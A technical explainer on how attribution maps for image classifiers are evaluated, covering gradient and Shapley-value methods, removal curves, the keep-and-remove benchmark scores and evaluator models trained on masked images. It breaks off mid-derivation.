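# How attribution maps for image classifiers are benchmarked: SHAP-style and gradient-derived scores

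## Attribution maps and the basic ways to score them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class. An attribution map divides one of those scores among the pixels, or patches of pixels, giving each a number for how much it contributed. People usually view the map as a heatmap the size of the image and use it to check whether a classifier relies on the object itself or on something incidental, such as the background. Many methods produce attribution maps, and two methods applied to the same image and network often produce different ones. Choosing between methods requires a test, but their maps can't be compared with a correct one because nobody knows the true map for an ordinary network.

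*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compares two maps for a convolutional network that recognises digits, using a handwritten zero from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. One map comes from Integrated Gradients, which averages derivatives of the network's score. The other comes from leave-one-out, which blanks one pixel at a time and records how much the score changes. The Integrated Gradients map puts high values on the empty space in the middle of the digit, while the leave-one-out map does not and looks more scattered. Most people would prefer the first map, since a zero does have a hole in the middle.

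Ancona and colleagues then tested both maps by setting pixels to zero one at a time, starting from the top of each map's ranking, and measuring the change in the network's score. At first, removing the pixels that leave-one-out ranked highest changed the score more. After about 20 pixels, Integrated Gradients did better, so which map is better on this test depends on how many pixels one removes. Their explanation is that leave-one-out captures the effect of each pixel alone, while Integrated Gradients captures the combined effect of many pixels, since blanking one pixel in the hole hardly matters but blanking a lot of them does.

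Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that an expert cannot supply the true map without first understanding how the network decides, which is what the map is meant to show. Test results are also hard to interpret. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain that when a map does badly on a test, the fault may lie with the attribution method, the network, or the unnatural images that the test creates by altering pixels. They found no experiment that could separate these causes and instead stated properties that a good method should have, though most other researchers have continued to use tests.

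### The target score, the baseline and the replacement

The target score is the output that the map explains. It can be the raw class score, or logit, which the network computes just before its last step. It can also be the class probability, which the softmax function makes out of all the logits together: $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$, where $s_c$ is the logit for class $c$. The choice matters, as the derivative of the probability shows:

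$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

A map for the class probability $p_c$ also reflects how each pixel affects the scores of rival classes, and the derivatives of $p_c$ shrink towards zero as $p_c$ approaches 1. Two studies can apply the same method to the same picture but explain different quantities.

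A baseline is the reference input from which an attribution method measures contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues reason that blaming something for an outcome means comparing the outcome with what would have happened in its absence, and for images they suggest a black picture, provided the network gives it a score near zero. This has a side effect. A method that multiplies by the distance from the baseline gives nothing to a pixel that already equals the baseline, so with black as zero, a black ball on a white background can never light up, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observe. (In the MNIST example the hole could receive attribution only because the encoding gave background pixels some value other than zero.)

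The replacement is what a test puts in place of removed pixels, such as grey, blur, noise or generated content. It is distinct from the baseline, which is part of the attribution method, even when both are black. The choice of replacement can change how the methods rank, as a later section discusses.

### Methods that work backwards from the score

Below, $f(x)$ is the target score for image $x$, $x'$ is the baseline and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. Most of these methods are several years old, but researchers still compare them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods, including most of those described here, on eight networks.

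The input gradient is the derivative $\phi_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the score changes when pixel $i$ changes by a tiny amount. Its best-known weakness is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. The gradient at the input $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so the variable receives an attribution of zero even though it produced the entire increase.

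Input×Gradient multiplies the derivative by the pixel value, $\phi_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. In a linear model this product is the amount the feature adds to the total, and it can reverse the ranking that the gradient gives. Ancona and colleagues use the example of two investments that grow to a capital of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But someone who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second gets 105,000 of the final sum from the first and only 10,000 from the second. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes that a gradient is measured in output per unit of input, while an attribution is measured in units of output.

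Integrated Gradients (IG) replaces the derivative at the image by its average along the straight line from the baseline:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the saturating example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, IG attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. IG needs 20 to 300 gradient computations, compared with one for the input gradient.

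Expected Gradients averages IG over many baselines drawn from the data, so black pixels no longer automatically get zero attribution, as they do with a black baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. They estimate the average by sampling a baseline together with a point on the line between that baseline and the input. Software libraries often include a close variant under the name GradientSHAP.

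SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the image. Smilkov and colleagues had noticed that the gradient varies widely between images that look identical to a person, which makes its value at any single point rather arbitrary. They chose noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and about 50 copies by judging the results by eye.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) traces gradients back only to the last convolutional layer, rather than to the pixels. That layer's feature maps $A^k$ are coarse grids (14 by 14 in the networks used in the paper) that preserve position. Averaging the gradient of the logit over each grid gives a weight $\alpha_k$, and the attribution map is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$, enlarged to the size of the image. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map does not show regions that count against the class.

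Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and hands it back layer by layer. Each neuron $k$ passes its share $R_k$ to the neurons below it in proportion to what they fed into it, so that neuron $j$ collects

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ the weight of its link to $k$. Several variants of the rule exist. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common one, in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, gives the same map as Input×Gradient.

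### Methods that hide parts of the image

Leave-one-out, or occlusion, is the most direct attribution method: $\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the image with pixel or patch $i$ blanked. Its results depend heavily on patch size. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map concentrates on the main subject only when the patches are large.

A Shapley value is a feature's average effect on the output when added to the others, over all orders of adding them. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and there are $M$ features, then

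$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a uniqueness result about explanations that assign each feature one number and add the numbers up. Among these explanations, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the total matches the network's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the network changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination of features.

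The number of sets in the sum doubles with every feature, so nobody computes it exactly for pixels. KernelSHAP groups the pixels into patches, hides random sets of patches, and fits a linear regression that predicts the score based on which patches remain. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make this regression return Shapley values. A set of $s$ patches out of $M$ gets weight $(M-1)/\big(\tbinom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)\big)$, which favours sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. DeepSHAP is faster but more approximate. It computes Shapley values for the small components of a network and combines them backwards through the network, using the rules of DeepLIFT, an earlier method that propagates differences from a baseline.

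Shapley values and IG add up to the same total but can split it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented IG, give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero for both variables and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. IG gives $x_1$ the whole output of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller variable all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each variable ½, because whichever variable is changed from its baseline to its input value second raises the minimum from 0 to 1. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Removal experiments cannot settle such a disagreement, because both methods describe the function correctly.

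RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) darkens random parts of the image thousands of times (8,000 for one network) and gives each pixel the network's average score for the versions in which that pixel stayed visible. Like the other methods in this group except DeepSHAP, it needs no access to the network's internals.

### The removal curve

The test in the MNIST example is the commonest way to score a map. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set it out for colour images. In its basic form it runs as follows:

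1. Record the target score for the untouched image.
2. Sort the pixels or patches by attribution, highest first.
3. Put the replacement in place of the first few and record the score again.
4. Carry on down the order until the image is gone, or until some fixed share of it is.
5. Plot the score against the share removed and take the area under the curve.

Suppose an image has four patches and a class probability of 0.9. Removing the patches in map A's order brings the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while map B's order brings it to 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is 0.275 for A and 0.45 for B. Map A gets the better (lower) score because it ranks the most important patch first.

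Samek and colleagues, in 2015, replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, stopped after 100 squares (15.7 per cent of the image) and averaged over 5,040 images from each of three collections. They reported the area above the curve, so in their figures high is good. They also ran random orderings as a floor, and it proved useful: LRP came first on all three collections, but on one of them gradient maps did worse than chance. (Several of the researchers had also invented LRP.)

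A steep drop in the score does not always mean that an attribution map is good. When Samek and colleagues compared three methods in their 2020 review, the IG curve fell fastest and then levelled off. In one example, removing 10 per cent of an image's pixels eliminated most of the score for a dog that still looked almost intact. IG had highlighted the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, so changing them fooled the network without removing the dog from the image.

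Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the test's two best-known forms, deletion and insertion. Deletion starts from the full image and sets pixels to a constant, most important first. If the map is right, the class probability falls early, so the area under its curve should be low. They use a constant rather than blur because a good classifier fills in small blurred regions from their surroundings. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. With a good map the probability rises quickly, so the area should be high. They start from a blurred copy because sharp-edged pieces on a plain canvas can look like other objects (an oval piece may pass for a balloon).

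On ImageNet photographs and the network ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The four methods in that experiment ranked in the same order on both scores, for this network and a second one, but the two scores do not always agree. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that insertion favours spread-out maps, which bring in secondary evidence early, while deletion favours sharp ones. RISE does well on insertion, and the paper's own method does well on deletion. The paper prefers deletion, arguing that it tests the network near the real image while insertion begins far from it. That argument is fair for the early part of the curve, but by the end deletion has also reached an empty image.

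### Order, size and sign

Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, complain that it is still unclear what each evaluation technique rewards. This depends partly on which aspect of the map a test uses. The removal curve uses only the order of the pixels. A map that gives four patches the values 10, 5, 2 and 1 gets the same curve as one that gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, although the two maps imply very different contributions from each patch. Other tests, such as sensitivity-n and infidelity (both discussed later), use the size of the values. They check whether the attributions of some pixels add up to the change in the classifier's score when those pixels are removed. These tests suit some methods better than others, because not every method is designed to produce values that add up.

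| Method | Can a value be negative? | What the values add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, SmoothGrad | Yes, unless one takes absolute values | Nothing in particular |
| Input×Gradient | Yes | The change from a zero image, in special cases such as linear models |
| IG | Yes | Score minus score at the baseline |
| Expected Gradients | Yes | Score minus average score over the baselines |
| Grad-CAM | No | Nothing in particular |
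| LRP | Yes | The score, apart from what bias terms absorb |
| Leave-one-out | Yes | The total change, only if features do not interact |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP | Yes | Score minus score with all features absent |
| RISE | No, when it explains a probability | Nothing in particular |

A negative attribution should mean that the pixel counts against the class, and Ancona and colleagues confirmed on MNIST that removing such pixels can raise the score. The sign of a gradient, however, shows which way to change the pixel to raise the score. Smilkov and colleagues note that a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. For this reason, they found absolute values clearer on ImageNet, while in MNIST the sign carries information because digits are always white.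 Anyone drawing a removal curve therefore has to choose between sorting pixels by signed value, which puts strongly negative pixels last, and sorting by absolute value, which puts them among the first.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of these tests assess faithfulness, or whether the map describes what the network does. A map can also be plausible, meaning it marks what people find important. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing maps with boxes or outlines people have drawn around objects, or by asking people directly.

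How faithfully a map reflects the network's reasoning can easily differ from how well it matches the object in the image. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that if a network recognises a car partly by the road under it, a faithful map will mark the road, and a score based on a box around the car will count that as an error. Samek and colleagues (2015) describe the reverse case, in which a map shades every stroke of a handwritten 3. It matches the outline perfectly but explains little, because an 8 has those strokes too, and the gaps on the left make the digit a 3.

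An attribution map can be useful even when it highlights regions that seem irrelevant to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from a search engine to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they added pictures of male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The improvement suggests that the map correctly showed what the network relied on, though better-balanced training data might have raised accuracy regardless of what the map showed.

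Low agreement with human outlines is hard to interpret. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared maps for 11 networks with outlines of animals and of disease in chest X-rays, and found accurate networks whose maps had almost no overlap with the marked region. Either those networks used cues from elsewhere in the image or the maps were wrong, and comparing maps with outlines cannot show which. In one of the X-ray sets, the marked region also covers only 1.4 per cent of the average image, so a map can easily miss most of it.

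A faithful map is not necessarily easy to read. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues used a heatmap's file size as a rough measure of how much a viewer has to absorb. On the VGG-16 network, heatmaps averaged about 700 bytes for occlusion and 5,800 bytes for IG, which had the fastest initial drop on the removal curve.

### Two labels for tests

Much of the disagreement about which attribution method is best concerns two groups of faithfulness tests. SHAP-style scores come from the Shapley-value literature. They keep or remove features in the order the map ranks them and measure the model's output. Gradient-derived scores come from the literature on gradient methods and usually check whether the map predicts how the output changes. These categories are not standard, and some tests came from neither literature. The removal curve grew out of work on LRP, and the deletion and insertion tests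 grew out of work on RISE.

The labels "SHAP-style" and "gradient-derived" refer only to where a test came from. Either kind can rank any attribution method, because each test needs only a network and a map. For example, Erion and colleagues ranked Expected Gradients, IG and the plain input gradient with the 18 keep and remove scores in the SHAP software package, and Expected Gradients came first on most of them. Likewise, one can compute sensitivity-n for a map from KernelSHAP.

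## The SHAP-style view: keep or remove the highest-ranked pixels

The 18 keep and remove scores that put Expected Gradients ahead were first used on medical records rather than images. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced TreeExplainer, a fast way to compute exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees, and a benchmark to compare it with other attribution methods. Because a feature can be important in different ways, the benchmark has separate tests for features that raise the model's output, features that lower it, and features the model depends on to get the answer right. A good map should identify all of them.

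For example, snow in a photograph might raise a network's score for "wolf" while a collar lowers it. Hiding both at once could leave the score unchanged, so a single curve might make both look unimportant. Separate curves for the pixels that raise the score and those that lower it would show both effects.

The full benchmark had 21 scores, 18 of which were keep and remove scores. The other three covered running time, how closely the attributions add up to the output, and whether a method guarantees consistency, SHAP's condition that an attribution never falls when its feature comes to matter more. TreeExplainer performed best overall on a kidney-disease dataset and two synthetic ones. Exact Shapley values add up to the output and are consistent by definition, so the keep and remove scores are the more informative part of that result.

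### Building the 18 scores

Each score combines three choices. The tester either keeps the top-ranked features and hides the rest, or hides the top-ranked features and keeps the rest. The tester ranks features by positive attribution, negative attribution or absolute size, and hides them by mean masking, resampling or imputation. The abbreviations list these choices in order, so KPM is Keep Positive with mean masking and RAI is Remove Absolute with imputation.

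| Ranking | Keep the top features | Remove the top features | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (most positive first) | High is good | Low is good | Model output |
| Negative (most negative first) | Low is good | High is good | Model output |
| Absolute (largest first) | High is good | Low is good | Accuracy |

To compute Keep Positive for one input, the tester hides every feature and then restores those with the most positive attributions, recording the model's output at eleven fractions. Features with negative attributions stay hidden. Lundberg and colleagues averaged this curve over 100 test inputs for each of ten models, trained on different splits of the data, and took the area under it. Using only eleven fractions saves a lot of computation, since the kidney data has 333 features and resampling needs 100 runs of the model at each fraction.

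A small example shows what the signs add. Suppose a model adds up the contributions of four features, +4, +1, 0 and −3, and a hidden feature contributes nothing. With a map that has exactly these values, the test restores the +4 and then the +1, so the output goes 0, 4, 5 and stays at 5. The area under that curve is 4.125. A second map has the same sizes but no signs (4, 1, 0 and 3), so the test restores the −3 second. The output then goes 0, 4, 1, 2, 2, and the area is 2. Keep Absolute gives both maps the same score because it ranks features by size alone.

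Ranking features by size mixes those that raise the output with those that lower it, so there is no reason to expect removing them to move the output in a particular direction. Lundberg and colleagues therefore measured accuracy in the absolute scores. *Benchmark XGBoost explanations*, a later tabular example in the SHAP software library, uses the model's loss instead. Like accuracy, loss depends on the correct answer, but it also reflects changes too small to flip a prediction.

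### Three ways to hide a feature

A model needs a value for every input, so hiding a feature means giving it another value. Mean masking uses the feature's average. Resampling takes the hidden features' values from a random training example, repeats this 100 times and averages the model's outputs. Imputation estimates the hidden features from the visible ones, using the correlations in the data.

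Resampling and mean masking both approximate the model's expected output given only the visible features, which is the quantity $v(S)$ that SHAP uses in the Shapley formula. Resampling estimates it correctly if the features are independent. Mean masking also requires a linear model, so that the average input produces the average output.

Neither accounts for correlations between features, so both can create impossible inputs, such as a patient with anaemia and a normal red-cell count. Imputation tries to prevent this by assuming that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution and filling in the most likely values. As Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge, this rewards methods for giving credit to correlated features. Suppose a model uses feature A but not feature B, which is nearly a copy of A. If the tester hides A and keeps B, imputation recovers A from B and the output barely changes,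 so keeping B looks as good as keeping A.

Retraining the model with the features missing is a more thorough way to deal with unnatural inputs. Lundberg and colleagues considered this at length but left it out because they judged that retraining, though informative, can mislead in certain situations. It also takes a lot of computation. The benchmark code in SHAP contains retraining scores, and according to its comments, each test input needs its own retrained model because each has its own set of important features. With 100 inputs, ten models and about ten fractions, a single score would require about 10,000 trainings. The code also has a version that retrains only once, and it prints a warning that retraining can evaluate models incorrectly.

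### Seventeen wins out of 18

When Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with IG and the input gradient, they also scored a random map. (Lundberg and Erion are authors of both papers.) The comparison used synthetic tabular data with 60 normally distributed features, some of them in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and a label that was a linear function of the features. They trained the model on 900 examples and computed the scores on another 100.

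Expected Gradients beat IG on 17 scores. The exception was Keep Absolute with imputation, where it lost by 0.919 to 0.920. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ from a one-tailed binomial test. The test treats each score as a fair coin toss between two equally good methods and gives the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 tosses:

$$p = \frac{\binom{18}{17} + \binom{18}{18}}{2^{18}} = \frac{18 + 1}{262{,}144} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$$

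This is correct only if the 18 scores are independent, but they all come from one dataset and the same test examples, and many of them measure almost the same thing. Suppose a model adds up feature contributions $c_i$ and outputs $f_0$ when every feature is hidden. If $S$ is the set of features at the top of a map's positive ranking, keeping $S$ gives the output $f_0 + \sum_{i \in S} c_i$, and removing $S$ gives $f(x) - \sum_{i \in S} c_i$. These outputs always add up to $f_0 + f(x)$, so a map that gains on Keep Positive must gain equally on Remove Positive. The same holds for the negative pair. Resampling and mean masking also agree for a linear model, apart from sampling noise, so the eight positive and negative scores that don't use imputation amount to two comparisons.

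The model in this experiment learned a linear function, and its scores follow the pattern closely. Expected Gradients leads IG on all eight of those scores, by 0.064 to 0.076. If the 18 scores held only four independent comparisons, for instance, the probability of winning all four by chance would be 1 in 16, which is weak evidence. Erion and colleagues also tested a second dataset, without the correlated groups, and Expected Gradients came first or tied for first on all 18 scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but the labels in that dataset were also linear, and neither dataset resembles photographs.

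In that table, where higher is better, the input gradient scored 0.096 on KPM, close to the random map's 0.033 and far below IG's 3.667. On KAM it scored 0.838, much nearer to IG's 0.905 than to the random map's 0.593. The two results differ because the labels are linear. A feature with weight $w_i$ and an average of zero contributes $w_i x_i$, but its gradient is $w_i$. Since $x_i$ is negative as often as it is positive, the gradient's sign doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the output. The gradient's size is still useful, because features with large weights tend to make large contributions.

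### From tables to photographs

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) adapted four of the scores to ImageNet photographs: KPM, KNM (Keep Negative), KAM (Keep Absolute) and RAM (Remove Absolute). KPM and KNM use the logit of the target class. KAM and RAM use top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs whose highest-scoring class is correct.

The M still stands for masking, but the replacement is now a blurred copy of the photograph. Hesse and colleagues chose a Gaussian blur with a kernel of 51 by 51 pixels and a standard deviation (sigma) of 41 to make the result look heavily blurred. The weights at the middle of each side of the kernel are still 83 per cent of the weight at its centre, so the blur is close to a plain average over a square nearly a quarter as wide as a 224-pixel image. It destroys texture and outlines but leaves broad areas of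 colour. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that no choice of replacement is obviously right, and in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), switching from blur to the mean colour changed the ranking of the methods. Partly blurred photographs are also unlike anything in the network's training data, a problem that other researchers address with an evaluator model trained on masked images.

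Their results for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, were:

| Method | KPM (high is good) | KNM (low is good) | KAM (high is good) | RAM (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, 128 gradients | 7.57 | 1.67 | 25.22 | 11.12 |
| Expected Gradients, one sample | 4.92 | 2.97 | 20.49 | 13.76 |
| Input gradient | 3.62 | 3.88 | 20.78 | 11.82 |
| Random map | 3.68 | 3.68 | 14.12 | 14.10 |

For the random map, KAM and RAM should agree, because keeping a random part of the image is the same as removing a random part. They differ by only 0.02, and KPM and KNM agree exactly. The table has no error bars, but this agreement suggests that random variation in the pixel order hardly affects the averages.

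IG comes first on all four scores. Which method comes second depends on whether the score uses signs. On the signed scores, KPM and KNM, one-sample Expected Gradients clearly beats the input gradient, which does slightly worse than chance. On the absolute scores, the gradient does better than Expected Gradients, narrowly on KAM (20.78 against 20.49) and by a wide margin on RAM, where Expected Gradients barely improves on the random map.

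The gradient's results match those on the synthetic data, probably for the same reason. As with the dark and white balls in the previous section, the sign of a gradient does not show whether a pixel counts for or against the class. Expected Gradients recovers some of this information by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline. But when the baseline is a single random photograph, the size of that difference is largely accidental, which may be what damages the absolute ranking.

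The table should not count as evidence against Expected Gradients in its usual form. Hesse and colleagues used only one sample because they wanted methods efficient enough to run at every training step, and one sample requires a single gradient computation. Erion and colleagues used 200 samples in their benchmark and found that the attributions stabilized after 100 to 200.

### Networks without biases

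The main purpose of Hesse and colleagues' paper was to make IG equally cheap. Most layers of a network multiply their inputs by weights and then add a constant, called the bias. If every bias is zero and the network uses only operations such as ReLU and max pooling, doubling the input doubles every logit. More generally, $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$ for any $\alpha \geq 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ and cancelling $\alpha$ shows that the gradient is the same at $\alpha x$ as at $x$, and so at every point on the line from zero to the image. The average in the IG formula then equals the gradient at the image itself:

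$$\phi_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\, d\alpha = x_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The right-hand side is Input×Gradient, so in a bias-free network, IG with a zero baseline needs one gradient computation instead of dozens or hundreds. The saturation example in the previous section, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, cannot occur in such a network because it depends on constants. Without them, the logit rises linearly from the baseline to the image. This result holds only for the logit, because softmax does not preserve the scaling.

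Removing the biases lowers accuracy only slightly. Hesse and colleagues trained three networks with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes, fell from 79.21 to 78.54 per cent for AlexNet, from 90.44 to 90.25 for VGG16, and from 92.56 to 91.12 for ResNet-50. In the ordinary AlexNet, Input×Gradient differed from IG by 79 per cent on average. Without biases, the difference was 1.2 per cent, which they attributed to the approximation used to compute IG.

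On the bias-free AlexNet, the two methods accordingly tie on KPM (7.38), KNM (2.21) and RAM (11.68), and are within 0.04 of each other on KAM. The plain input gradient beats both on RAM, with 11.25. In this network, the IG map is the gradient map with each gradient multiplied by the pixel's value. The multiplication raises KPM from 3.87, close to a random map's 3.81, to 7.38, but makes RAM worse. A researcher who reported only one of these two metrics could therefore conclude either that the multiplication is essential or that it does harm, depending on the metric.

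### Should a good method do well on all four?

Hesse and colleagues hold that a high-quality method should perform well on all four scores, and they dismiss the input gradient as uncompetitive despite its RAM result. There is a good argument for this view on the signed scores, KPM and KNM. If a network adds up contributions, the map of true contributions has the best possible KPM and KNM, since no other choice of pixels has a larger positive or negative sum. The gradient does no better than chance on these two scores, so it cannot be finding the true contributions.

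The claim is weaker for the absolute scores, because even a perfect map can score lower on KAM than a flawed one. In the earlier example with contributions of +4, +1, 0 and −3, suppose the network classifies the image correctly whenever the output is above 1.5. The true map restores the +4, then the −3, then the +1, so the classification is right, then wrong, then right again. A map that wrongly ranks the −3 last keeps the classification right from the first restored feature on. Its area is 0.875, against 0.625 for the true map, because restoring evidence against the correct class lowers accuracy, however important that evidence was.

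The keep and remove scores can also conflict with each other when an image contains redundant evidence. Suppose a network recognises a bicycle if it sees both wheels, or if it sees both the handlebars and the saddle. Each of the four parts is one patch. To do well on KAM, a map must put a complete pair at the top, such as the two wheels, so that the network recognises the bicycle after two patches. To do well on RAM, it must put one patch from each pair at the top, so that removing two patches breaks both pairs. No ranking can do both:

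| Top two patches | KAM (high is good) | RAM (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Both wheels | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| One wheel and the saddle | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Shapley values don't resolve the conflict. By symmetry they give each patch ¼, so the ranking comes down to how the software breaks ties.

This kind of redundancy is common in photographs, and researchers respond to it differently. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) distinguishes maps that capture all the information about a class from maps that capture only a minimal sufficient set. It mainly uses curves produced by removing the least relevant inputs first, arguing that they capture redundant information better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that looks for a compact set of pixels sufficient for the prediction, and warns readers not to interpret its masks as importance maps in the classical sense. There is no reason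 to expect such a method to do well on RAM, because it may mark the wheels and ignore the handlebars and saddle.

Published results also show that which method scores better can depend on whether pixels are kept or removed. In one set of results in *Learn to Rank* (2026), IG beats a method called MDA on deletion (0.148 against 0.160, lower is better), but MDA beats IG on insertion (0.550 against 0.496, higher is better). *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which did not use images, compared different ways of computing Shapley values and found that none led on every measure. Those that concentrated attribution on fewer features did better on insertion but were more sensitive to small changes in the input.

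We can reasonably expect a good method to beat a random map on every score that fits the meaning of its values, but not to win on every score. By that standard, the input gradient's failure on KPM and KNM matters only to someone who reads the signs of a gradient map. Many people view such maps as absolute values, and for them KAM and RAM are the relevant scores. KNM is also uninformative for maps with only positive values, such as those from RISE. These maps have no negative pixels to keep, so the photograph stays blurred at every fraction and they all get the same score.

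### The same scores under other names

Recent image studies often use scores similar to these four, though the names and details vary. *DecomCAM* (2024) reports KAM and RAM, but it measures the class score instead of accuracy and replaces pixels with the image's mean value. Its overall measure is KAM minus RAM. In the bicycle example, that difference is zero for both rankings, so it would not show the one way in which the rankings differ.

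*What Pixels Are Enough?* removes pixels from the least to the most relevant, as KPM does, but replaces them with the mean colour and gives pixels with negative values no special treatment. *Learn to Rank* has a "positive" column for removing the most relevant pixels first and a "negative" column for removing the least relevant first. The "negative" column is therefore closer to Keep Positive than to Keep Negative, and high values in it are good.

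*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) comes closest to RAM. It removes a growing share of the most salient pixels from photographs in 100 ImageNet classes and tracks top-1 accuracy, with random removal for comparison. Every method beat random removal. For the first 20 per cent of pixels, the paper generally rates RISE and an occlusion method highest, and explains that they can raise accuracy by removing irrelevant pixels. That explanation fits removing the least salient pixels first, but the paper describes removing the most salient first. A high curve is good in the first case and bad in the second, so it is hard to know what their lead means.

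The SHAP library's *Image Data Explanation Benchmarking* demonstrates Keep Positive and Keep Negative on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It uses inpainting, which extends the surrounding picture into the hidden areas. This is the nearest equivalent of imputation for photographs. The original imputation needs the correlation between every pair of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its table of correlations would have more than 22 billion entries.

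Anyone comparing new scores from the library with old ones should check which version produced them. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, corrected faulty calls in the file that computes the benchmark scores. The notes do not list which scores were affected.

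## SHAP-style scoring with a model trained on masked images

The keep and remove scores described so far are computed on pictures unlike the whole photographs the network was trained on, so a drop in the class score may only reflect that difference. Estimates of Shapley values for photographs are also hard to check. On small tables of data, researchers can compare a fast estimate with exact values, but a photograph divided into a 14 by 14 grid of patches has 196 features, so computing exact values would mean evaluating about 10⁵⁹ sets of patches.

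Even good approximations are slow to compute. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, ran KernelSHAP until its estimates settled. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, this took between 30 minutes and two hours per image, so a benchmark of 1,000 images would take three to twelve weeks at that rate.

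Covert and colleagues also measured how much masking changes an ordinary network's predictions. They hid random patches in several ways and compared the class probabilities with those for the whole image. Most ways of hiding patches made little difference when less than a quarter were missing. As more patches disappeared, the probabilities from ordinary networks moved further from those for the whole image, while the probabilities from networks with extra training on masked images stayed closer. This is the reason for scoring maps with an evaluator model, a network trained on partly masked images, instead of the original network.

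### Training the evaluator

For each training image $x$, the researcher records the original network's class probabilities $f(x)$, hides a random set of patches, and adjusts the evaluator $g$ so that its output for the visible patches $x_S$ comes closer to $f(x)$. The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\sum_c f_c(x)\log\frac{f_c(x)}{g_c(x_S)}\right]$$

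The evaluator can't match $f(x)$ exactly, because many different photographs could contain the same visible patches. For one set of visible patches, the only part of the average that depends on $g$ is $-\sum_c \mathbb{E}[f_c(x)\mid x_S]\log g_c(x_S)$, which is smallest when

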